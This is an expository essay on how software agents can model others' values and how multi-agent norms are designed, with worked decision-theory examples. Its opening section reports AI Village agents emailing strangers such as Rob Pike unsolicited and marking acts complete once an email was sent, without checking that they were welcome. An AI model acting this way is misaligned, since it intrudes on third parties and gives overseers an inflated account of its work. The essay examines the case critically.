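# Modelling Other Agents' Values and Designing Shared Norms in Multi-Agent Systems

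## Values, norms and the two questions

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents that act in a shared environment, so one agent's actions affect the others and people nearby. Computer scientists have studied such systems for decades. Two questions they study are how an agent should act when someone other than its user bears the consequences, and which rules should hold among the agents. These questions have become more practical because agents that run on language models can now write to strangers without a person reading the message first.

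One example comes from AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. On 22 December 2025 the organisers told ten language-model agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. The agents had email accounts and worked with little supervision. According to the project's own page, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), they sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you notes to programmers and educators. One agent found the address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, in a public code archive and sent him a note. Pike responded furiously in public, as Willison (2025) recounts in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied only "Stop". At least one recipient, who runs a chair-caning business, replied warmly.

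The organisers had asked the agents to confirm that each recipient appreciated the gesture, but the agents mostly confirmed only that the email had been sent. A language model wrote AI Digest's day-by-day story, which carries a warning about errors, but the logs that Willison extracted also show that the agent declared the Pike email a completed act of kindness as soon as the "message sent" notice appeared.

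One diagnosis is that the agents reasoned badly about Pike. They worked from their instructions and a guess about what a famous programmer would like, and gave little thought to what he cares about. Another is that the system lacked a rule against emailing anyone who had not written first. The organisers added that rule the next day. These diagnoses raise two questions, how agents should model the values of others and how to design norms for them to share.

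- Whose values must an agent reason with: only its user's, or also those of the people it affects?
- Should ethical conduct come from each agent's reasoning, or from norms designed for the system?

The two questions are partly independent, since a designer can weigh everybody's values while writing the rules and then build agents that only follow those rules. Researchers have given four main answers: that an agent needs only its own user's values and the norms, that it must weigh the values of everyone it affects, that a designer should set norms for the whole system, and that the agents should choose and revise their norms together.

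### Agents, principals and stakeholders

An agent is software that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes how older agents ran on beliefs, goals and plans that a programmer wrote out explicitly. A language-model agent's behaviour comes instead from training data, prompts, memory and tools, and nobody can easily inspect what it has learned. Much of the theory of norms dates from the time of the older agents, and it often assumes that an agent holds a norm as a formula it can look up.

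A stakeholder is anyone whom an agent's action or the system's rules affect. In the Village, Sage was the principal and Pike was a stakeholder with no agent of his own and no say in the set-up. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) gives a more serious example. When a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and the physician make decisions in the system, but the patient, who has the most at stake, generally does not. A peer is another agent in the same system, together with its principal.

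### Values

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He distinguishes ten by the motivation each expresses: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the list had missed, but these fit the existing ten. Schwartz grants, however, that no test can settle whether such a list is complete.

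The ten values form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposing ones conflict. Pursuing achievement, for example, often leaves less time for benevolence, such as helping people in need. Almost any action promotes some values and works against others, so their relative importance guides the choice. People are seldom aware of this; Schwartz (2022) notes that values come to mind mainly when an action brings two cherished values into conflict.

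A value preference is how much one value matters to someone compared with another in a given context. Including context goes a little beyond Schwartz, who treats a person's ranking of values as a stable trait. Murukannaiah and colleagues describe Charlie, who is visually impaired and prefers safety to privacy when travelling, so Charlie's agent photographs the surroundings and shares the pictures with friends. If a trusted friend is travelling with Charlie, the agent has no reason to give up that privacy. Schwartz can accommodate this case, since he holds that a value influences action only where the context makes it relevant. But the agent still could not use questionnaire scores for Charlie's ten values to decide whether to share the photograph.

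Software also needs values to be defined more precisely than by a word such as "equality". In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) propose expressing each value as a context-specific goal that an outcome can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. Gender equality becomes equal pay and promotion at work, and an even split of chores at home. For equality of wealth, they suggest the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, with a stricter threshold for an agent that ranks equality high. A human chooses these goals, and in doing so makes many of the moral decisions.

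### Norms

Values belong to individuals, whereas Montes and colleagues hold that norms belong to the society of agents as a whole. A norm is a shared standard that says what members of a system must, may or must not do, and that members can break. Norms are also more specific than values. For example, "do not email people who have not written first" is a norm that reflects the value of privacy. The value alignment of a norm is the degree to which a given value is promoted when the norm is in force. Alignment therefore depends on consequences, and Montes and colleagues accept the implication that no norm is moral in itself.

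A prescriptive norm is one that a designer or the members state and put in force, like the Village's ban on unsolicited email. A convention is a regular pattern that arises without anyone prescribing it. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates this process in a network with no rules or penalties. Each ordinary agent adopts whichever of two behaviours it has recently seen more often among its neighbours. In many configurations, a small minority that never switches eventually leads the whole population to adopt its behaviour. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment in which groups of language-model agents formed shared conventions unprompted.

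A social norm in the ordinary sense has features of both. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) adopts a test from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. Someone follows a social norm because they expect enough others to follow it, and expect those others to think they should follow it too and perhaps to punish them if they don't. Without the expectation of punishment, it is a convention. People follow a moral rule out of conviction, whatever others do.

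The two standard ways to enforce a prescriptive norm are regimentation, which makes the forbidden action impossible, and sanctions, which reward compliance or penalise violation. Regimented rules are still called norms, even though nobody can break them. The Village shows both the appeal and the limits of regimentation. Willison at first thought that the organisers should have disabled the agents' accounts instead of adding a line to their prompt. He then realised that agents with free use of a computer could open a webmail account somewhere else. *Governing Governance* (2017) points out that regimentation works only where someone can build a barrier to the forbidden action, and that such a barrier also blocks justified violations, such as speeding in an emergency.

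A designer can put exceptions in the sanction and keep the obligation itself simple. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy program in which an agent called Alice has three seconds to meet an obligation. If she fails, a separate rule fines her unless she is in an emergency. A further norm can then give another agent, Bob, two seconds to collect the fine or be removed from the system. However, a sanction follows the violation, by which time the email is already in Pike's inbox. The Village's ban, as the organisers described it, used neither device. They put an instruction in the prompt and watched whether the agents followed it.

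### Three uses of a model of a peer

An agent may also model what a peer values. It can use that model to predict what the peer will do, to weigh what matters to the peer, or to judge whether the peer acts well. These uses are easy to confuse, but each needs its own argument.

Prediction is the most familiar reason to model another agent's values. In the experiments in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), one player picks between two ways of allotting payoffs to both players, and another predicts the pick, sees the answer and tries again in the next round. The researchers model the predictor as assigning probabilities to the different weights the chooser might put on their own payoff, the other player's payoff and the gap between them. After each round, probability shifts towards the weights that made the observed choice likely. The predictor doesn't have to wish the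 chooser well to do this, just as a swindler may have an excellent model of a victim's values.

Weighing a peer's preferences means treating them as reasons in the agent's own decision. One mechanism Murukannaiah and colleagues suggest is a stand-in for guilt. The agent incurs a penalty on its user's behalf whenever it acts against the value preferences of someone it affects, and anticipating the penalty discourages it from acting that way.

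In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) want agents to judge one another so that they can decide whom to work with and whom to punish. In their demonstration, an agent named Robin Hood holds that one should give to the poor and believes that Paul is the only poor man around. Little John gives to Peter, which Robin Hood judges unethical by its own beliefs and principles. When Robin Hood instead uses Little John's beliefs, on which Peter is poor and Paul is rich, it judges the gift ethical. The two verdicts differ over a fact, not a value, so a judge with a perfect model of Little John's values but no knowledge of his beliefs would still have misjudged him.

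When a call comes in at the library, an agent that manages calls on someone's phone has to weigh how much the other readers care about quiet, but it doesn't need to predict their behaviour or judge their characters. To choose a time to call a colleague back, it only needs to predict correctly whether the colleague's agent will put the call through. When a peer has marked its last three calls as emergencies, the phone agent has to judge whether the peer was acting properly before letting a fourth ring out loud.

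### Individual and systemic postures

An ethical posture is the rule by which an agent or a system takes different people's value preferences into account. Murukannaiah and colleagues distinguish two kinds. An individual posture governs how one agent responds to the preferences of those its actions affect. A systemic posture governs how designers specify the whole system, including its norms, given the preferences of all its stakeholders. The two can differ because people who join a system may not share its designers' outlook. In the Village, an agent with a considerate individual posture might have written to the chair-caner and left Pike alone. The organisers' ban protects Pike and everyone like him, but it also prevents the chair-caner from receiving a pleasant email.

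They argued in 2020 that AI ethics had looked almost entirely at single agents, such as a self-driving car that must choose whom to hit or an algorithm that makes biased recommendations. Even specialists in multi-agent systems, they said, mostly studied stakeholders' values in order to specify one agent. Cointe and colleagues had made much the same point in 2016. The focus on single agents matters because good directives do not guarantee good results. An agent can carry out an ethical instruction incorrectly, as the Village agents arguably did, or carry out an unethical one exactly as given, and the system needs some check on both. The 2020 paper is a short research agenda with no experiments, so it makes a case for studying the system level but does not show that system-level design works better.

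Two rules for choosing between options recur throughout the literature. The utilitarian sum adds up how well each option serves each person and picks the one with the highest total. Maximin picks the option whose worst-off person does best. Suppose an agent has to schedule a meeting between Ana and Ben, and scores how well each time serves what each of them cares about. The utilitarian sum picks the time with the highest combined score, while maximin picks the time whose lower score is highest.

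| Time | Ana | Ben | Sum | Worst-off | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 7 |
| 12:00 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 18:00 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The utilitarian sum selects nine o'clock and maximin selects noon. The last column is included because, unlike maximin, egalitarianism as Murukannaiah and colleagues define it minimises the disparity between people. This rule selects six in the evening, which suits both people worse than noon.

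Both the sum and maximin assume that Ana's and Ben's scores are on the same scale. Doubling all of Ben's scores leaves his ranking of the times unchanged, but noon then beats nine o'clock on the sum as well, by 14 to 13. If the agent knows only each person's ranking, it can't apply either rule. They are also rules about what ought to happen, and people may not follow them. Stanley and colleagues tested a formula that combines a person's own payoff, the average payoff and the lowest payoff, and it ranked 338th out of 526 at describing how their participants chose.

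The same rule can lead to different choices depending on whether an agent or a designer applies it. Suppose Ana and Ben meet twice, and their positions are reversed the second time, so that nine o'clock is worth 9 to Ben and 2 to Ana. An agent that applies maximin to each meeting chooses noon both times, and Ana and Ben each get a total of 10. A designer who applies maximin to the pair of meetings, and is willing to add up each person's scores over time, would do better to set the norm "always take the highest sum". Both meetings are then at nine, and Ana and Ben each get a total of 11.

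## The view that an agent needs only its own values and the norms

The agent that scheduled Ana and Ben's meeting knew how well each time suited each of them. Agents that deal with strangers rarely know this much about the others' preferences. On the simplest view of how such an agent should act, this doesn't matter much, because the agent should choose by its own values, which its principal or programmer gave it, and rely on the system's norms to protect everyone else.

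The main argument for this view is that the alternative requires too many assumptions. An agent that wants to predict its peers' choices from their values needs to know, for each peer, how that peer ranks those values, what it believes about the situation, and what it assumes about everyone else, including the agent itself. Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue in *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others* that such assumptions are often difficult to justify, and that agents which simply assume others are like themselves tend to do badly.

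Assuming that everyone wants only money works no better. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A respondent who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer with the same aim would offer as little as possible. When Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen pooled 37 papers on the game, they found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and respondents rejected 16% of offers. People also differ widely within a culture, so an agent can't be sure what someone will do just from knowing where they come from.

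An agent that ignores others' preferences need not be selfish, because its own values can include concern for other people. A parent playing for money with their child might value the child's winnings as much as their own. The agent can also learn from norms what others may expect of it. Two drivers who meet on a British road pass safely without knowing each other's values, because both know that cars keep left and that nearly everyone complies.

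Atkinson and Bench-Capon offer a way for an agent to take into account what others may do without first working out what those others want. The view that an agent needs only its own values and the norms depends on a method like this, though Atkinson and Bench-Capon do not claim that norms make knowledge of others' values unnecessary.

### Reasoning from values to an action

Their method is a form of value-based argumentation, in which arguments for different actions compete and a ranking of values decides between them. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon trace the idea to the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that whether an argument succeeds depends on its audience. They represent an audience by its ranking of values. An agent deciding for itself is its own audience, and it reasons roughly as follows.

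1. It describes the situation as a set of states. A joint action, made up of one action by each agent at the same time, moves the world from one state to another. The agent's own choice can therefore lead to different states, depending on what the others do.
2. It labels each of these transitions with the values that the transition promotes or demotes.
3. It builds arguments from a template: in these circumstances, do this action, to reach that state, which achieves a goal and promotes a value.
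4. It looks for objections with a list of seventeen questions, such as whether the circumstances are really as it believes and whether the action would also demote some other value.
5. It settles the objections by its own ranking. An objection defeats an argument unless the agent ranks the argument's value above the objection's.

Suppose Sarah wants a holiday, and someone objects that she can't have one if she buys a new car. If she ranks the holiday above the car, she can accept that the objection is true and still go. She can't dismiss a factual argument in this way, because factual arguments carry the value "truth", which every audience must rank first.

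Sometimes arguments attack one another in a circle. If the arguments in the circle serve at least two values, then somewhere an argument serving a less important value attacks one serving a more important value. That attack fails, which breaks the circle. The agent therefore ends up with a single set of surviving arguments, unless all the arguments in some circle serve the same value.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon demonstrate the method on an old puzzle. A farmer must cross a river with a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds, in a boat that holds him and only one of them. He ranks keeping the chicken and the seeds first, then making progress, then the dog's company. He takes the chicken first, because any other choice either loses him something or makes no progress. Later he could make progress by taking either the seeds or the dog, and he takes the dog for company. Choosing each move this way,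 he solves the puzzle without planning ahead.

He can do so only because he knows exactly what the animals will do if left together. People and other agents are less predictable, and the last of the seventeen questions is whether others could act to bring about a different state.

### Allowing for what others may do

Earlier versions of the method handled that question badly. The agent picked the joint action it wanted, such as mutual cooperation, and argued for its own part in that action. It often had to answer the objection that the other player might defect by claiming that the other player wouldn't, which required a theory of that player's preferences.

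Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2017), in *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, have the agent argue for its own action instead, taking into account every joint action that contains it. The agent gives each value a weight. The utility of an outcome is the sum, over all the values, of the weight times the extent to which the outcome promotes or demotes that value. If *p* is the probability that the others act so as to produce the outcome the agent hopes for, then

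expected utility of an action = *p* × utility of the hoped-for outcome + (1 − *p*) × utility of the worst outcome.

If an action has more than two possible outcomes, using the worst one gives a lower bound. This is cautious, but one very unlikely disaster can count heavily against the action.

They apply the formula to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. They measure gains and losses relative to 1, because a player can always secure at least that much by defecting.

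| Values the player recognises | Cooperating, if the other cooperates / defects | Defecting, if the other cooperates / defects | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money | 2 / −1 | 4 / 0 | Always defect |
| Also the other's money, at half weight | 3 / 1 | 3.5 / 0 | Cooperate if *p* is below 0.67 |
| Also guilt at exploiting a cooperator | 3 / 1 | 2.5 / 0 | Always cooperate |

The player needs an estimate of *p* only in the middle row. If guilt plays no part and the player puts weight *w* on the other player's money, cooperating is better when *p* is below (4*w* − 1)/(1 + *w*). The player should therefore always defect if *w* is below a quarter and always cooperate if it is above two-thirds. This supports the view, since an agent that cares enough about its partner, or very little, can act without predicting anything.

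In the middle row, oddly, cooperation becomes more attractive as the other player becomes more likely to defect. A player who gives the defector's gain of 4 half weight counts it as 2, which outweighs the player's own loss of 1. In a sample dialogue, an opponent complains that someone with these weights would be happy to be exploited.

In *Argument Schemes for Reasoning About the Actions of Others*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon turn the results into arguments an adviser could put to a player. The strongest is that an action does better than any alternative, whatever the other player does. A weaker one is that the action's expected utility is never negative, so it does no harm even if another action might do better. The adviser can also argue that the action is better as long as *p* lies in a certain range, but then has to defend the claim that *p* is in that range.

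The method also works for larger groups. Ten peers with three options each can act in 59,049 combinations, but the agent only has to consider the outcomes that might follow its own action, so it can treat all the others as one. The group's rules still affect the probability of each outcome. If three respondents each have a one-in-six chance of rejecting a fair offer, and they decide independently, they will accept it about 93% of the time by majority vote but only about 58% of the time if they must be unanimous.

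### The test on the Ultimatum Game

Atkinson and Bench-Capon tested whether the method could reproduce what Joseph Henrich and colleagues found when people in fifteen small-scale societies played the Ultimatum Game. The test used six values: each player's money, each player's contentment, generosity and equality. Atkinson and Bench-Capon weighted these values for several of the societies, based on descriptions of daily life there. The Lamelara of Indonesia, who hunt whales in large crews, got a high weight for generosity, while the Machiguenga of Peru, who cooperate little outside the family, got a weight only for the proposer's own money. A "low" offer is below 35% of the money, and a "fair" offer is between 35% and 50%.

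| Society | Offer the method predicts | Most common offer |
|---|---|---|
| Lamelara | Equal | 50% |
| Orma | Equal | 50% |
| Machiguenga | Low | Under 25% |
| Ache | Equal | 50% |
| Hadza | Equal, or low if the chance of acceptance exceeds 0.4 | Equal in a large camp, 20% in a small one |
| Gnau and Au | Fair, or low if the chance of acceptance exceeds 0.4 | 40% (Gnau), 30% (Au) |

The match is good but proves little, because Atkinson and Bench-Capon chose the weights themselves from the same study that reported the offers, and they say the profiles reflect their own opinions. They propose a better test, which is to measure people's values with a questionnaire first and then predict their play. The match is also weaker than it looks for the Gnau, who rejected 40% of offers. A 60% acceptance rate is above the crossover, so the method should have predicted a low offer from them too, unless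 low offers were rejected much more often than the rest.

The test is also in tension with the view it is meant to support, because it uses assumptions about people's values to predict what they will do, and the method was supposed to make that unnecessary. If the results are encouraging, they support modelling other people's values as well.

The Gnau and Au often refuse offers above half, because in their culture accepting a large gift creates an obligation that the giver can call in later. A proposer who cares about the respondent but measures that concern in money would think a very large offer kind. An agent's own values can determine how much it cares about someone else, but it still needs some idea of what is good for them. In this model, the agent introduces that idea at the second step, when it labels the transitions. For instance, one label marks the respondent as content after accepting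 a good offer. That label is an assumption about the respondent's values, even though the agent treats it as part of its own picture of the world.

### Where the probability comes from

Suppose two agents can each choose whether to contribute to a shared project. One scores the outcomes by its own values, including any concern it has for the other agent.

| | Partner contributes | Partner withholds |
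|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 8 | 2 |
| Withhold | 5 | 4 |

If the partner contributes with probability *p*, contributing is worth 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 6*p*, and withholding is worth 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + *p*. Contributing is therefore better when *p* exceeds 0.4. When *p* is 0.6, contributing is worth 5.6 and withholding 4.6. When *p* is 0.3, they are worth 3.8 and 4.3. For a given *p*, the calculation is the same whether the partner contributes out of generosity, from fear of a fine or because a programmer left it no choice.

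The method doesn't supply *p*, so the agent has to estimate it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest looking at whether the other player is a relative or a team-mate, or at the results of experiments. They add that such facts may also be reasons to care more about the other player's payoff, which would also change the threshold. The agent can also use a record of past behaviour. If the partner contributed in 12 of the last 20 rounds, 0.6 is a sensible first guess, and the agent only needs to be confident that the true figure is above 0.4. With a stranger, the agent can start from how often people comply with the relevant norm.

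A record of past responses is sometimes a better guide to how people will act than any theory of their values. Respondents rejected 80% of low offers in the large Hadza camp and 31% in the small one. A proposer who reasoned from what the Hadza value in general would have expected the same rejection rate in both camps.

But records are reliable only while conditions stay the same. Suppose the partner contributed 12 times out of 20 under threat of a fine, and the organisers then abolish the fine. To tell whether to expect more of the same, the agent now needs to know *why* the partner contributed, which a count of contributions doesn't show. Estimating motives is hard, but so is predicting behaviour in new conditions without knowing them. A defender of the view should probably concede this and let the agent use what it knows of a peer's values as evidence about *p*. The agent would then use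 the peer's preferences only to predict the peer's behaviour, and would give them no weight of their own.

### Reasons to keep a norm and reasons to break it

The view also relies on norms, and agents may not follow them. In *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, Bench-Capon points out that the designer of an open system can't assume that every agent will share an ethical code or obey the norms it encounters. An agent needs a reason to comply, and Bench-Capon looks for that reason in the values the norm serves.

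His example adapts Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each can either play or do unpleasant work that produces food for the winter. Whoever plays will starve unless the other shares. Anyone who values life above pleasure has a reason to work, so their society might adopt a norm against playing. Some will still be tempted to play and hope that somebody feeds them. A second norm, against giving food away, removes that temptation.

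It is harder to say why the ant should obey the second norm. If it refuses the grasshopper only to keep its own winter feast, it puts its pleasure above the grasshopper's life. Bench-Capon considers this selfish and cites a test under which a moral agent does not put its own lesser values above the more important values of others. The ant can pass this test by appealing to justice, because the grasshopper chose to play and now wants to live off the ant's work. A society that ranks mercy above justice might prefer a norm that the ant must grant the first request for food and refuse the second.

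An agent that knows what a norm is for can also work out when to break it. The rule that British drivers keep left serves safety and progress. When a parked lorry blocks the lane, a driver who obeys the rule has to stop, which makes nobody safer. If the other lane is empty, moving into it restores progress at no risk. Driving along the pavement would also restore progress but could endanger pedestrians, so the driver can use the same values to decide how to break the rule. If a car is approaching, a driver who pulls out is relying on the other driver to stop, and most drivers would wait.

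This makes the view more plausible, because the agent no longer has to treat every norm as binding in every situation. It also puts more weight on the agent's values.

### Choosing between plans

Many of an agent's decisions involve no norm. *No Pizza for You*, by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, describes how values could guide a robot that orders and serves meals to an elderly person. The robot's main value is to support its user, so it works with the user's values of desire (getting the food one wants), health, wealth and sustainability. Each has a target and a current level, which falls over time if nothing serves that value. For each plan, the robot works out how far every value would still be below its target, squares the shortfall, multiplies it by the value's relevance to the task and adds up the results. A value above its target adds nothing to the total. The robot chooses the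 plan with the lowest total, and the squaring makes a badly neglected value count for much more than a slightly neglected one.

In one example, all the values are equally relevant and have a target of 100. Desire is at 110, health at 50, wealth at 80 and sustainability at 20. A frozen meal would change these by +10, +10, −7 and +15, giving a total of 6,554. A pizza from the local shop would change them by +20, −3, −20 and +8.5, giving about 9,521. The frozen meal should clearly be chosen, because the pizza is better only for desire, which is already above its target. Yet Cranefield and colleagues report that their program chose the pizza, so either the published figures or the result must be wrong.

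The example still shows how concern for others can enter through the user's own values. People outside the house matter to the robot only because its user cares about sustainability. Cranefield and colleagues leave decisions that involve several agents to future work. Their model also gives some support to those who doubt that an agent can infer others' values from their behaviour. The robot's priorities shift as the levels rise and fall, so a peer that saw it order toast on Monday would learn little about what it would order on Friday.

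### When the norms give no good answer

No rule yet forbade unsolicited email when the AI Village agents wrote to Rob Pike. A defender of this view can reply that the agents needed to reason better about their own values, allowing for how a stranger might respond, and did not need a model of Pike's values. Suppose an agent scores a welcome note at 3, an unwelcome one at −10 and sending nothing at 0. It should then write only if the chance of a welcome is above 10/13, or about 77%, and an agent with no evidence about strangers has no grounds for assuming the chance is that high.

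That would have spared Pike, but an agent with a single estimate for all strangers would also not have written to the chair-caner, who was pleased to hear from it. To tell the two apart, the agent needs to know something about each of them. It can't easily ask them, because that would also mean sending an unsolicited email.

Norms can also conflict. Suppose a park bans vehicles, another rule requires ambulance crews to reach their patients, and someone has a heart attack in the middle of the park. Lawyers have standard ways to rank conflicting rules, such as preferring the more specific rule or the one from the higher authority. If those don't settle it, the agent can ask what each rule is for. The ban is meant to protect people in the park, and letting the ambulance in serves that purpose here. The crew can work this out without knowing anything about the patient's particular values.

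Other conflicts are harder to resolve. Suppose the ant has promised the grasshopper food in return for a summer of singing, but the harvest fails and there is only enough food for one of them to survive. Ants will decide differently depending on whether they rank honesty above their own lives. A defender of the view can accept this, because in value-based argumentation reasonable agents are expected to disagree about what to do. But the grasshopper's survival then depends on which ant it happened to deal with.

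Bench-Capon cites a test under which an agent should not put its own lesser values above others' more important ones. The test works when everyone ranks the values the same way, as with life and pleasure. It is less help to the phone agent in the library, which needs either to know how much quiet matters to the other readers or to have a norm that settles the question.

A clear norm can also ignore someone's interests. The rule against giving food away makes sense for a grasshopper that chose to play, but it would also let the grasshopper starve if it fell ill and couldn't work. Defenders of this view have a good answer, which is that refusing an ill grasshopper doesn't serve justice, so an ant that cares about others' lives should break the rule. The ant needs no special knowledge of the grasshopper's values, since nearly everyone wants to live.

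Protecting a person's interests is harder when those interests are unusual. Suppose the norms allow Charlie's agent to share its photographs of the street with friends, and most passers-by don't mind, but one of them is hiding from a violent former partner. If the agent's model doesn't represent the harm a photograph could do to her, even kind values won't make the agent hesitate to share it.

The defenders' best reply is to improve the norm. A rule that agents must blur strangers' faces would protect her without requiring any agent to know her story, and she may well prefer that to having agents guess at it. But whoever writes the rule has to know, even if the agent doesn't, that some passers-by care a great deal about not being seen. Until somebody writes it, Charlie's agent can comply with every norm and still put her in danger. Her case supports the view behind Elessar, a framework for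 agents that take other people's values into account, that compliance is too weak a standard.

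## The view that an agent must weigh the values of those it affects

In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) call an action legitimate if it complies with the norms, but say that a just action must also be fair to the people it affects. Charlie's agent acts legitimately when it shares a photograph of the street, but the woman hiding from her former partner has good reason to complain. In their view, an agent should represent what matters to each person affected and weigh it when deciding.

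The best argument for this view is that norms are general and can fail to protect people whose interests are unusual. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, mention a lung patient whose colleagues don't wear masks. If the office has no mask rule, the colleagues are complying with the norms. An assistant that books meetings could also put them all in a small, windowless room without breaking a rule. To notice the problem, it would have to know how great the risk to the patient's health is and how much the patient cares about that risk compared with, say, attending in person.

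An agent that relies on its own idea of what is good for people may overlook their values, and copying its user won't necessarily help. *Analyzing Privacy Dynamics Within Groups Using Gamified Auctions* (Aydın, Ulusoy and colleagues, 2026) had people play a game about shared privacy. Players often pushed for their own preferences in ways that reduced other people's privacy, though they sometimes worked together to protect someone else's.

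The norms may also be unfair. Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, warns that exploitative norms can emerge when agents act only out of self-interest. An agent that relies on the norms to protect others may therefore be relying on norms that self-interested agents produced.

The people affected often can't protect themselves. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found visible effects on third parties in 30 of the agent artifacts it examined, but those third parties rarely received notice or had a way to challenge what the agent did. This supports giving people notice and a remedy as much as it supports building considerate agents. But a remedy comes after the harm, and only the agent is in a position to consider third parties beforehand.

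An agent that weighs the values of others still needs norms. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues argue that without norms, an agent would need a complete understanding of values to act well, which is hard to achieve. Their framework, Elessar, uses both norms and values.

### How an Elessar agent decides

An Elessar agent has one primary user and any number of other stakeholders. The running example is Gimli, an app that shares its user's location. When the user is with somebody, a post also reveals that person's location.

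Frank, a student, has promised his mother, Grace, to keep her informed of where he is when he's away from home. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who has forbidden him to share Harold's location publicly. Gimli can share Frank and Harold's location with everyone, with their mutual friends, or only with Grace.

The agent starts with a score for how far each option promotes each person's values. Gimli considers pleasure, privacy, recognition and security, so with two people there are eight scores per option. The scores depend partly on whether the option complies with the norms and on any sanctions that would follow. Frank and Harold also give each value a weight. Frank gives pleasure and recognition a weight of 2 and the other two values 1, while Harold gives privacy 4 and the others 1.

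Elessar then adapts VIKOR, a method for making decisions with several criteria. It compares each option with an ideal in which every value gets its best available score.

1. For each person's values, the agent finds the best and worst scores among the options.
2. It works out what an option loses on each value: weight × (best score − this option's score) ÷ (best score − worst score). If all the options score the same on a value, the loss is zero.
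3. It adds up an option's losses to get *S*, the total loss. A low *S* is good for the group as a whole.
4. It takes the largest of those losses as *R*. A low *R* means that the option doesn't sacrifice any one value heavily.
5. It rescales *S* and *R* so that each runs from 0 for the best option to 1 for the worst, and combines them:

*Q* = *k* × rescaled *S* + (1 − *k*) × rescaled *R*.

The weight *k* lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the agent considers only the total loss, and at 0 only the largest single loss. The agent chooses the option with the lowest *Q* if the next-lowest *Q* is higher by at least a threshold *h*, or if that option also has the lowest *S* and the lowest *R*. Otherwise it may choose any option whose *Q* is within *h* of the lowest. The threshold reflects the user's attitude to risk.

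### Frank and Harold in Times Square

For example, Frank's pleasure scores 1 if Gimli shares with everyone, 0.5 if it shares with common friends and 0 if it shares only with Grace. Pleasure has a weight of 2, so his losses are 0, 1 and 2. With *k* at 0.5, the same calculation for the other values gives these results.

| Share with | Frank's losses | Harold's losses | *S* | *R* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
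| Everyone | Security 0.5 | Privacy 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | Pleasure 1, recognition 1 | Privacy 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Only Grace | Pleasure 2, recognition 2, security 1 | None | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Gimli shares only with Grace. The middle option, sharing with common friends, would be legitimate but unfair. Harold banned only public sharing, so this option would break no norm as long as Grace is one of those friends. But it would reduce Harold's privacy exactly as much as telling everyone, and an agent that checked only whether norms were followed would not detect this.

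The result depends on *k*. Sharing with everyone has a *Q* of 1 − *k* and sharing only with Grace has a *Q* of *k*/3, so the two are equal when *k* is 0.75. Above that, Gimli would share Harold's location with everyone, against Harold's explicit wishes. Gimli can do this because Elessar doesn't force its agents to comply with norms. So whoever sets *k* decides how much Frank's fun can count against Harold's privacy.

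The result also depends on how the method measures regret. Ajmeri and colleagues describe *R* as the worst-case regret of an individual, but the formula takes the largest loss on any single value, and a person can lose on several values. Frank loses 5 in total if the agent shares only with Grace, which is more than Harold loses under either alternative. If the agent applied maximin to each person's total loss, it would rule out sharing only with Grace. The other two options would then tie, and the agent would tell everyone because that option has the lower *S*. One can still defend Elessar's choice on the grounds that one grave loss is worse than several moderate ones, but that is a different principle from protecting the worst-off person.

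Sharing with common friends is worse than sharing only with Grace on both *S* and *R*, so there is no reason to choose it. Yet if Gimli didn't offer it, the other two would tie at *k* = 0.5, because the method measures each option against the best and worst available. For the same reason, small differences can look large. If Harold's privacy score had ranged only from 1.4 to 1.5, the worst option would still have counted as a loss of 4 for him.

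### Testing Elessar in simulated societies

Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students, 81% of them men. The students said how they felt about sharing personal information and chose whom to tell about their location in situations such as studying in a library, being stuck in a hurricane or visiting a bar with a fake ID. The researchers then simulated 580 agents, each with the attitudes and choices of one respondent. At every step, each agent moved to a new place and chose to share its user's location with everyone, friends, companions or no one.

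They compared four strategies. In the first, Elessar agents used the method above. The second followed only the primary user's preferences, which the researchers say is how location sharing on social networks works today. The third picked the most restrictive of the policies people wanted, and the fourth picked the most common one.

| Strategy | Mean experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
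| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Primary user only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
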